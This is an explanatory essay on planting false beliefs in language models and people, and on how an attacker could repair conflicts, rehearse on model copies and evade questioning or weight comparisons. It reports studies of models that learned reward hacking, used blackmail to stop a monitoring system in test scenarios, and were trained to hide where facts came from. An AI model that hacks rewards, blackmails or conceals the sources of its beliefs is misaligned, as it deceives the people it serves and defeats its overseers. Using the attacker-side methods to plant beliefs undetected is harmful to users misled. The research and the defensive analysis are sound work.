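What a person believes also affects what she learns from experience. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a planted belief does the same in a model. Their test used *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, for example by writing a program that quits before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave more widely, for instance by deceiving users or helping with harmful plans. One remedy is to include a prompt throughout training that says hacking is acceptable here. The model still learns to hack, but the wider misbehaviour mostly doesn't follow. Jose and Stastny asked whether planting the same idea before training would work as well.

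Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents set in a world where reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. They then gave it eleven tests of belief, most of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The model endorsed reward hacking more than the original model when asked directly, when challenged, and when judging hacked answers. Next, they trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which encouraged it to hack.

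The planted belief did not protect against misbehaviour. On a misbehaviour score averaged over ten measures, four models with the belief scored 0.37 to 0.55 after learning to hack, and five models without it scored 0.25 to 0.36. Models that had the prompt instead scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. Part of the difference was there before the hacking began, because the documents had already raised the score on one measure. Without that measure, learning to hack added 0.134 to the score of the models with the planted belief and 0.033 to the others.

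In other cases, documents can change what a model learns from later training. Jose and Stastny also wrote roughly 19,000 documents stating that AI systems that hack tend to judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not make. A model that was trained on these documents and then learned to hack cited consequences much more often when justifying its answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone.

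Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add a new association but can't override an existing one of similar depth, such as the link between cheating at tests and being generally untrustworthy. If they are right, the planted belief left an older one in place, and the older one determined what the model learned next. They suspect that their documents even strengthened the old link. Their evidence comes from one model and one set of coding problems, and 200 million tokens of documents is tiny compared with a model's original training. Still, an attacker who relied on the eleven tests would have concluded that the planting worked.

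### Telling real things from invented ones

It is harder to look for damage to beliefs that have nothing to do with the planted fact, since the attacker has no list of consequences to go by. Sutradhar and Roger found some by asking about things that don't exist. They used 24 invented names, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, and paired each with a real thing of the same kind, such as olivine and the Irrawaddy River. They asked the model whether each one is real or fictional, wrote the start of its answer ("It is"), and measured how probable the model found each of the two words as the next one. The model's probability that a thing e is real is then

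p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)),

averaged over several versions of the prompt. *Reality separation* is the average p(e) for the real things minus the average for the invented ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a model that can't tell them apart scores 0.

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After training on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
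| After training to accept facts from its prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Training on a single false fact made the models rate invented things as real with a probability of about a third, up from less than one in a hundred, but did not make them doubt real things. Separation fell much less for famous fictions such as Hogwarts, from 0.992 to 0.925. The training seems to have weakened an assumption that unfamiliar names are probably made up, which would make sense because the training documents confidently describe people and discoveries that are new to the model.

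None of this damage follows from the planted fact, since cakes baking at 450°F would imply nothing about orrenite. The examined set of consequences therefore leaves it out, and an attacker who repaired everything in that set would still have a model that takes made-up minerals seriously. The extra repairs come from the method of planting, so the attacker can't estimate them by working out what the belief implies. Ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the damage either, since scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed, but an examiner could notice it with just a list of invented names.

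The measure captures a model's first reaction, with reasoning switched off, and a model that reasoned first might do better. But another of Sutradhar and Roger's results is consistent with this one. They used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The average was 0.534 when the original model read a false fact, and 0.324 when a single-fact model read a false fact they had used to train a different model.

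In the study of the two Llama models, training on false facts also narrowed the gap between the probe's average ratings of plain truths (the Great Wall of China is in China) and plain falsehoods (Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*). In the larger model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on everyday dialogues did not change the gap, so the author attributes the loss to false facts in particular. But training on mathematics problems lowered the gap to 0.75, so some of the loss may come from training on any unfamiliar kind of text.

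### How new facts damage old ones

True facts can do damage too, if they are new to the model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 8,000 facts that were new to it and 8,000 it already knew. Its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell by about 15 percentage points. When they left out the new facts, accuracy held steady.

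The model then learned which countries various made-up places are in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. After the model learned a million facts about these places, its accuracy on real facts had fallen by 39 points. When the places had random codes instead of names, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

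Here again it helps to picture the model as a lookup table, in which each name has a key. In the account that Kaplan and colleagues give, learning a fact with the key $k_{new}$ changes what the model retrieves for an older key $k_{old}$ in proportion to how much the two overlap:

$$\text{change for } k_{old} \;\propto\; k_{new} \cdot k_{old}.$$

The keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap a good deal, so training the model to place Bergadena in Greece also pushes it towards placing Milan there, even though the new fact doesn't contradict anything the model has stored about Milan.

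Resemblance may not be the whole explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that errors occur even on unrelated knowledge, and that they increase as the share of unfamiliar facts in the training data rises.

Kaplan and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't require a list of the damaged beliefs, which could save an attacker a lot of searching. They added a penalty for drifting away from the answers the model gave at an earlier stage of training. The loss shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. But the penalty might hold back changes the attacker wants, because it discourages all drift from earlier answers, including in related beliefs that should change to fit the planted fact.

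Planting a fact can change a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. In one of Jose and Stastny's tests, a model learns that a system for detecting misbehaving AI is about to start work, and finds material it could use for blackmail to prevent the launch. The original Llama model almost never misbehaved in this test. After training on the documents about reward hacking, and before any hacking, it misbehaved about 90% of the time. Mixing in far more ordinary text did not help, and Jose and Stastny aren't sure of the cause. Sutradhar and Roger saw misbehavior fall in a similar scenario. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters used blackmail in 121 of 240 trials before their training, while a version trained to accept false facts from its prompt did so in 33 of 240. Both changes would have been hard to predict from the planted facts.

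### Sharing the cost across many facts

If each planted fact needs its own training and does its own damage, both add up quickly when an attacker plants hundreds. When Zhao and colleagues instead added more facts to the same training run, accuracy fell steadily as they went from 20 facts to 4,000, even though they increased the amount of training in proportion.

Sutradhar and Roger avoid this by training a model to believe whatever appears in a marked slot of its prompt. Success on simple questions about new facts rose from 0.09 to 0.65 with 100 training facts and to 0.86 with 10,000, so each tenfold increase after the first 100 added about 0.1. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, because the model has to learn one habit rather than store the facts it will be tested on. More examples make that habit more general.

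The largest run of the shared method used 100 documents per fact, or about a million in all, while a single-fact model took 10,000. The shared method therefore needs fewer documents once an attacker wants to plant more than about a hundred facts. Each fact after that takes only a sentence in the prompt, but the attacker must keep control of the prompt for as long as the belief has to last. The shared training also did less damage to the model's ability to distinguish what is real from what is not, with a separation of 0.842, compared with 0.620 for single-fact training.

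The beliefs it produces are weaker when challenged than those of single-fact models. Still, in conversations about 80 false facts, the model held to the false fact after two rebuttals 47% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning its prompt raised the figure to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that such training may teach a model to hide where a fact came from without strengthening its belief in the fact.

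The habit carried over better to some facts and models than to others. On false facts from two public datasets, success after training on 4,000 facts was about 0.6, compared with 0.76 on facts from the study's own collection. A model with 27 billion parameters went along with the facts about 90% of the time, but presented them as its own knowledge in at most 20% of answers.

The effect also spread beyond the slot. When Sutradhar and Roger put plainly false statements elsewhere in the prompt, the count of words like "false" in the model's internal activity was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. An attacker who trains a model to trust one slot may therefore also make it less sceptical of the rest of its prompt.

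### Why other experiments find wide spread

In several other experiments, small changes had broad effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that training on narrow, harmless-looking data shifted models' political views broadly, even when an equal amount of general text was mixed in. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), strengthening one belief that was important to a model also shifted a related belief, while an unimportant one stayed comparatively stable. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models trained to believe they were worthless with models trained to believe they were worthy. For most of the models tested, the "worthless" versions were 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own in tasks unrelated to the training. Their accuracy on factual questions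 changed much less.

Model size explains little of the disagreement. Planted facts spread more widely in the 3-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion one, but Slocum and colleagues also got them to spread widely in a 70-billion-parameter model. Jose and Stastny used the same 70-billion model with ten times as many document tokens, and their planted belief did not steer later training.

The type of belief seems a more promising explanation for how widely a change spreads. The experiments with the widest spread mostly planted attitudes, or beliefs that a model holds about itself, and an attitude can slightly shift many answers without any reasoning. A belief about oven temperatures affects a model's answer about a bakery's budget only if the model recalls the belief and combines it with other facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* seems to support this explanation.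 The study also trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, and the resulting shifts weakened on more distant subjects but still reached a later task that tested for gender bias.

But that comparison varies both subject and format, since the political views came in conversations and the social facts in documents. The format may matter more than the subject. After controlling for other differences, Zhao and colleagues found that facts about a character the model was to play were no easier to teach than facts about the outside world. Questions and answers, however, taught facts far better than encyclopedia-style articles did. Nobody has yet planted the same belief as a stated opinion and as a reported fact, then measured the effects of both on the same distant tasks.

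The tests also set different standards for spread. An experiment on ideology counts the ideology as having spread if many answers lean the expected way. A planted fact spreads only if the model gives the particular answers that follow from it. This is much harder to achieve, and an attacker needs it for the belief to be coherent. A broad shift in answers doesn't help with that, and it may create new conflicts where nobody has looked. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* measured only hand-picked categories, and its researchers acknowledge that they could not detect shifts they had not anticipated.

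## Repairing for questions the attacker cannot foresee

An attacker who repairs only part of a mind has to guess what people will ask. In Carla's case, the guess is that nobody will compare the mall story with the year her family moved. To decide which repairs to make, the attacker has to weigh the effort each one takes against the risk of leaving it out.

### What a repair is worth

Let p be the chance that somebody examines a conflict, d the chance that they then notice it, L the attacker's loss if they do, and c the cost of the repair. The repair is worth making if

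p × d × L > c.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the attacker would lose 1,000 hours of work if exposed. There is a 5% chance that somebody will bring up the mall and the move together in the next year, and a 40% chance that they will then notice the conflict. If the attacker leaves the conflict alone, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 20 hours, so a repair that takes five hours is worth making. Carla also remembers a wedding in the old village in the same week as the supposed trip to the mall. If the chance that anyone connects the two is one in a thousand, and the chance of then noticing the conflict is still 40%, the expected loss is 0.4 hours, and the attacker should ignore that conflict.

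To evaluate a cover story, the attacker adds up the expected losses from all the conflicts the story would remove. Under the rule, the attacker needs to remove nearly every conflict only when exposure would be ruinous or repairs take almost no effort.

The rule also treats each conflict as the only danger. Suppose the attacker's other mistakes already make exposure 87% likely. Repairing the year of the move can then save the planted belief only in the remaining 13% of cases, so the repair's value falls from 20 hours to 2.6, less than the time it takes to make. Each repair is worth more once the others are in place. An attacker who expects hard questioning may therefore do best by repairing either thoroughly or hardly at all.

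### How many questions it takes

To estimate p, the attacker needs to know how many questions people will ask and how often a question hits a conflict. Suppose that all questions are equally likely, that each is independent of the others, and that a share e of them hit an unrepaired conflict. The chance that at least one of k questions hits is

1 − (1 − e)^k.

If e, the chance that a question exposes a conflict, is 1%, then ten questions have about a 10% chance of exposing at least one, and a hundred have about a 63% chance. Even if an attacker has prepared for 99 of every 100 questions, a long interview will probably still expose a conflict.

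Real questions are not equally likely. People will ask Carla which mall it was far more often than what the weather was like. One common pattern is a *Zipf distribution*, in which the second most common item comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If a million possible questions follow this pattern, the n commonest account for this share of the questions people ask:

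(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000).

The table also assumes that 2% of the million questions, spread evenly over common and rare ones, hit a conflict before any repairs.

| Commonest questions prepared for | Share of questions asked | Conflicts repaired | Chance that 100 questions hit a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 20 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 200 | 47% |
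| 100,000 | 84% | 2,000 | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 20,000 | 0% |

The first 20 repairs cover half of what people ask. Each additional 16 percentage points then requires ten times as many repairs in total, so the last 16 points account for nine-tenths of all repairs. These counts are probably too high, because changing one stored belief can settle many questions at once. But the pattern explains why partial repair is tempting to an attacker, and why it is unsafe against someone who asks many questions.

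A fixed list of a million questions also makes the attacker's job look easier than it is. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* reports that 15% of the billions of queries its search engine receives each day have never been entered before. Many of these must be old questions in new words, which a repaired mind could answer, but no attacker could write out everything people might ask.

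The assumption that questions are independent leaves out two effects. A questioner might ask ten questions on each of ten topics, and the questions on a topic might all hit a conflict or all miss. If 1% of topics are bad, the hundred questions then count as only ten independent ones, and the chance of a hit is 10% instead of 63%. But a good questioner who gets an odd answer asks more about the same thing, so one hit makes further hits likely and raises the chance that somebody notices.

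The chances can also differ from question to question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula for the risk that a language model will misbehave at least once in n queries:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces the bad behaviour. For a given average, unequal chances make a hit more likely. If one question in a hundred is certain to hit and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but somebody who asks all hundred will hit the conflict every time.

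### Questions that follow from the story

Experiments on lying give some idea of how badly people do on questions they haven't prepared for. Monaro, Gamberini and Sartori (2017), in *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics*, had 20 people thoroughly learn the details on a false identity card, while 20 others kept their real identities. Everyone then answered yes-or-no questions by moving a mouse. Some questions were about facts on the card, such as date of birth and town of residence. Others were about things that follow from those facts, such as the person's age, star sign and the capital of their region.

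Liars and truth-tellers each made 2 errors in 240 answers to questions about the card. When the questions were about what follows from the card, truth-tellers made 5 errors and liars made 82. Classifiers that combined the errors with the path and timing of the mouse sorted people correctly at least 90% of the time, and the examiner didn't need to know the liars' true identities.

These people were lying, whereas Carla believes her story, but she could make some of the same errors. If an attacker changed her date of birth and nothing else, she might still remember her old star sign, much as Tom remembered his count of four grandchildren, and she would give it without hesitating. Each of the unexpected answers was only a step or two from the card, and an attacker could have worked them all out in an afternoon. It is much harder to think of doing this for every fact in a mind.

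Unexpected questions don't always expose liars. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019) told some students to plan to install a virus on a university computer, and others a program for making presentations. The first group prepared a cover story about a presentation. A supposed member of the IT staff stopped each student and asked about their intentions, then asked less predictable questions about planning, such as which part of the presentation was hardest to plan. The liars' answers were as detailed and plausible as the truth-tellers', even on the less predictable questions.

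One likely reason for the difference is that a date of birth fits only one star sign, while almost any answer will do for the hardest part of a presentation. If so, an attacker should concentrate repairs on questions with a single right answer and leave the rest to confabulation. Carla can safely imagine a coat if someone asks what the elderly woman in the mall was wearing, but she has less freedom to make up which school year it was.

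It also matters who judges the answers. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* describes a meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues in which interview methods that included unexpected questions produced correct judgements 71% of the time, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Levine and colleagues objected that the 71% average mixed two kinds of judgement. Statistical analysis of the transcripts was right 78% of the time, but human judges were right only 62% of the time. The attacker therefore has more to fear from statistical analysis of the answers than from a person judging them.

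### Meeting a conflict without seeing the attacker

Someone can run into a conflict without noticing it. If the victim and her questioners notice only one conflict in five, the chance that a question leads to a noticed conflict falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance that a hundred questions lead to at least one falls from 63% to 18%. Even people who notice a conflict seldom conclude that somebody has tampered with anything.

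Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a short film of a kidnapping and asked them to mark how far they agreed with 20 statements about it. As in other choice-blindness experiments, they then secretly altered some answers, here three per person, and asked each person to explain the altered answers.

Participants corrected 61% of the alterations. Yet only eight participants suspected that someone had changed their answers, and five of those eight said so only when the researchers asked at the end. When the others corrected an answer, they blamed themselves, as people had in the political surveys.

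The attacker's loss therefore depends on what the victim concludes. If she thinks she made a slip, the attacker loses one alteration and can try again. If she suspects tampering, she may question everything else the attacker has planted. A single figure for the loss doesn't show this difference. In this experiment, participants far more often thought they had made a slip, but they had no reason to expect a trick and nothing to lose by accepting one.

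A victim can also resolve the conflict by giving up the true belief. When participants accepted an alteration, 68% of their answers in a second questionnaire moved towards it. For unaltered statements, only 19% of answers changed at all. The second questionnaire came straight after the discussion, so some people may simply have wanted to seem consistent, and the experiment can't show that their memories changed for good.

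People who distrust their own memory may be especially likely to give up a true belief that conflicts with the planted one. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* describes research in which such people gave their recollections less weight when outside information contradicted those recollections. They were also more likely to report memories they no longer believed. If Carla is like this, and her brother insists she got lost at five, she may decide she is wrong about the year of the move and so make the attacker's repair herself. The same trait would work against the attacker if Carla's mother spoke to her first.

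Warning people doesn't necessarily help them find the conflict. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* tested several warnings on eyewitnesses whose choices the researchers had swapped. Some were about possible mistakes in general, and one explained how an original choice could get lost. The warnings led people to notice the swap sooner, but not more often.

### Repairing only when somebody asks

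An attacker who can keep watching the victim doesn't have to predict her questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the extreme case in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors, civilisations that can run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in one. As part of the argument, he asks how much of a world a simulator would have to compute.

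He answers that the simulator needs to include only enough to keep the simulated people from noticing anything irregular. The simulator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in a highly compressed form. When somebody is about to look through an electron microscope, the simulator can fill in what they will see. If a mistake occurs, the simulator can edit the brains of those who noticed it, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation in a way that avoids the problem.

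Some things still need real detail. A person usually can't check what an electron microscope shows against the rest of the microscopic world, but a computer uses tiny parts to produce results that people can verify independently. Bostrom therefore thinks the simulator may have to represent computers continuously, down to their individual logic elements. Carla's star sign and the old woman's coat differ in a similar way. The attacker can improvise an answer when asked, unless the questioner can find the answer another way.

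Repairing on demand can save many repairs. In the example with a million questions, 20,000 of them hit a conflict, so a hundred questions will hit only two on average. If each repair takes an hour, removing all the conflicts in advance takes 20,000 hours, while repairing on demand takes two hours for every hundred questions. But somebody also has to watch the victim day and night, which adds 8,760 hours a year. If the victim faces a hundred questions a year, repairing on demand will have taken more hours in total than repairing in advance after a little over two years.

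Bostrom's simulator needs little extra computing power to watch the brains it simulates, because it is already computing all of them. He estimates that simulating one human brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that simulating the entire mental history of humankind takes very roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations in total. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so it could run all of that history using less than a millionth of its power for one second. Simulating the surroundings takes little computing power by comparison, since human senses take in only about 10⁸ bits per second.

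Computing power alone may not be enough. Bostrom supposes that the simulator could also keep track of what everybody believes. A simulator that couldn't read beliefs would have to wait until somebody said or did something suspicious. By then it might be too late to make a repair unnoticed, though the simulator could still rerun the simulation.

An ordinary attacker has less control over the victim's surroundings as well. The victim may have repeated any improvised answer to other people, so later answers have to agree with it. Tom's surgeon can edit only Tom, whereas Bostrom's director can edit everybody who heard the first answer. Rewinding Tom's brain to yesterday would remove his suspicion, but it wouldn't retrieve the letter he posted to his aunt this morning.

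*The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 articles about people who came to believe, in most cases during therapy, that someone had abused them, and later took it back. One case comes close to repair on demand. A woman read about a lawsuit over therapy that resembled her own and began to doubt her memory of abuse by her uncle. She asked her therapist, who replied that her treatment had been very different. She later consulted a different therapist about her marriage and stopped seeing the first one, and eventually she no longer believed that the abuse had happened.

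The first therapist may have been sincere, and one person's account can't show why she changed her mind. Still, the belief lasted as long as somebody was there to answer her doubts. The lawsuit made her wonder how she had come to hold the belief, though it didn't contradict anything she believed about her uncle.

### What changes inside the mind cannot reach

Suppose the attacker could remove every conflict from Carla's beliefs. Philosophers have long discussed minds like this when studying what makes a belief *justified*, or reasonable to hold. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes an obvious difficulty for this view, the *isolation objection*. If coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to one another, a system of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and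 have nothing to do with reality. A related objection is that any coherent system has equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it.

Full repair would move Carla from one coherent system of beliefs to another. She could then examine her beliefs for the rest of her life without finding a contradiction, and by the simplest coherentist standard she would be justified in believing that she got lost in the mall. But the repair wouldn't change when her family arrived in the city. Her mother could still give the true date, and the deeds of the house and the register of the village school would still show it.

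Most coherentists answer the objection by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, such as what a person has just seen or heard. An attacker can't make all of these fit in advance, because some will come from experiences Carla hasn't had yet. She may open a drawer tomorrow and find a dated photograph that conflicts with the planted belief.

Such evidence should move her more if the sources are independent. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis on unreliable witnesses who separately tell the same story. Each could have told many different false stories, so they would be very unlikely to agree unless the story were true.

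Suppose the attacker has made Carla 99% sure that her family moved when she was four, when she was actually six. An outside source is eight times as likely to give her age as six if she was six as if she was four. Her odds on six start at 1 to 99, and each independent source that gives six multiplies them by eight. After one such source she should think six 7% likely, after two 39%, and after three 84%. Three documents might therefore overturn the planted belief even if the attacker has fully repaired the rest of her beliefs.

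If the three sources all depend on one person's word, they count as one, and she should stop at 7%. An attacker can exploit this without touching any of the sources. The cover story that Carla's parents agreed never to speak of the mall turns their denials from two pieces of evidence into one, or perhaps none. The encyclopedia also sets out a proof by Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson that if independent reports have no credibility individually, their agreement adds nothing. So if the attacker can get Carla to give her relatives' memories no weight, it doesn't matter how many of them agree. But a cover story about shame doesn't explain away the school register.

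People don't check their memories as thoroughly as they could. In *A robust preference for cheap-and-easy strategies over reliable strategies*, Nash, Wade and colleagues asked students to imagine that someone had challenged one of their memories, and to list five ways to find out whether the event had happened. Asking other people made up 46% of the suggestions, physical evidence such as letters or scars 20%, and photos or videos 12%. Students said they were more likely to use a method if it was reliable or took little effort, but effort mattered about twice as much as reliability. People still preferred easy methods when they imagined giving a statement to the police.

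Zhang, Nash and Otgaar (2023), in *Preference for cheap-and-easy memory verification strategies*, found that the preference for easy ways of checking a memory was strongest among people who distrust their memory. The victims readiest to doubt a planted belief may therefore be the most likely to just ask whoever is nearby. An attacker can predict that Carla will telephone her mother before she writes to the village school, and can prepare for the call.

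But the attacker can't prepare for everyone who might approach the target. In the studies that Otgaar and colleagues review, people cited external evidence, such as media reports, as the most important reason they stopped believing a memory of abuse. Another major reason was that others told them they were wrong. Other people often showed them physical evidence, whereas students in a comparison study said they would look for it themselves. Giving up the memory also took longer than forming it. These are small groups of people describing their own pasts, and taking back a memory doesn't prove that it was false. Still, their accounts suggest that a planted belief may survive for years if the target rarely checks it, and then fail because of something another person brings up.

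Melvin Quinney's case shows how long this can take. In 1991 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, largely because his ten-year-old son testified that Quinney had abused him. According to Otgaar and colleagues, the son had at first denied any abuse, but relatives, friends and psychologists had suggested to him that it happened. The son took back the claim in 2014, and Quinney was exonerated in 2023.

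A saved earlier copy of the mind differs from other outside records because the examiner can compare the two versions directly, without having to find a contradiction. People have only diaries and old letters for this, but a developer can keep a language model's earlier weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces that researchers can read by comparing its internal activity with the original model's.

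Repairs can make tampering easier to detect with this kind of check, because each one adds another difference between the mind and its earlier copy. A surgeon who makes seven changes to Tom's beliefs leaves more to find than one who makes four. The attacker therefore has to choose between hiding the planted belief from people who ask questions and hiding it from people who compare copies. But minds also change through honest learning, and a difference alone doesn't show which version is true. The saved copy also helps only if the attacker couldn't alter it. In Stille and colleagues' study, participants' own written answers misled them because someone else had changed the answers.

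### Copies for the attacker and for the defender

If a mind can be copied, the attacker can test the planted belief on copies first. The attacker plants the belief in a copy, questions that copy, repairs whatever goes wrong and tries again on a fresh copy that remembers none of the earlier attempts. Anyone with a language model's weights can already do this. Bostrom's director does something similar by rerunning a scene that went badly.

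How much safety does this buy? Suppose that after the last repair the attacker asks n new questions and none of them hits a conflict. A defender then asks a copy m further questions of the same kind. If the attacker had no idea beforehand what share of questions would hit, and treated every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the defender finds a conflict is

m / (n + m + 1).

If the attacker rehearses with 1,000 questions and finds no conflict, a defender who asks 100 has a 9% chance of finding one. The chance rises to 50% with 1,000 questions and 91% with 10,000. Rehearsal therefore works well only against a defender who asks far fewer questions than the attacker did.

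An attacker can learn more from the same rehearsal by estimating how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour. A language model may answer a query safely 99 times and unsafely on the hundredth, so Jones and colleagues estimate this probability, p, even for queries where no single answer has shown the behaviour. They turn p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger set.

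One method forecasts the risk of failure at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900. For requests for harmful information, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method was designed to help developers anticipate failures, and it wasn't tested on planted beliefs in the original study. An attacker might be able to use it to estimate how many questions a model would answer before it first contradicted a planted belief.

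The forecast assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, and an attacker can't guarantee that. Rehearsing a thousand questions about malls and mothers gives little information about how the planted belief will hold up when an examiner asks about school years. Jones and colleagues note that the forecasts are also sensitive to which queries happen to be in the small test.

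The defender can also put the same question to a hundred copies, none of which has heard the others' answers. If each has an independent 1% chance of slipping, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. She can also check whether the copies of Tom all invent the same job for his half-brother. Honest minds also vary when they are unsure, so she would need to compare these answers with the copies' answers about relatives she knows are real.

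Copying also lets a defender question the mind on a separate computer, out of the attacker's sight. An attacker who relies on repairing Tom whenever somebody asks an awkward question cannot repair that copy, which has only the repairs the attacker made before the defender took it.
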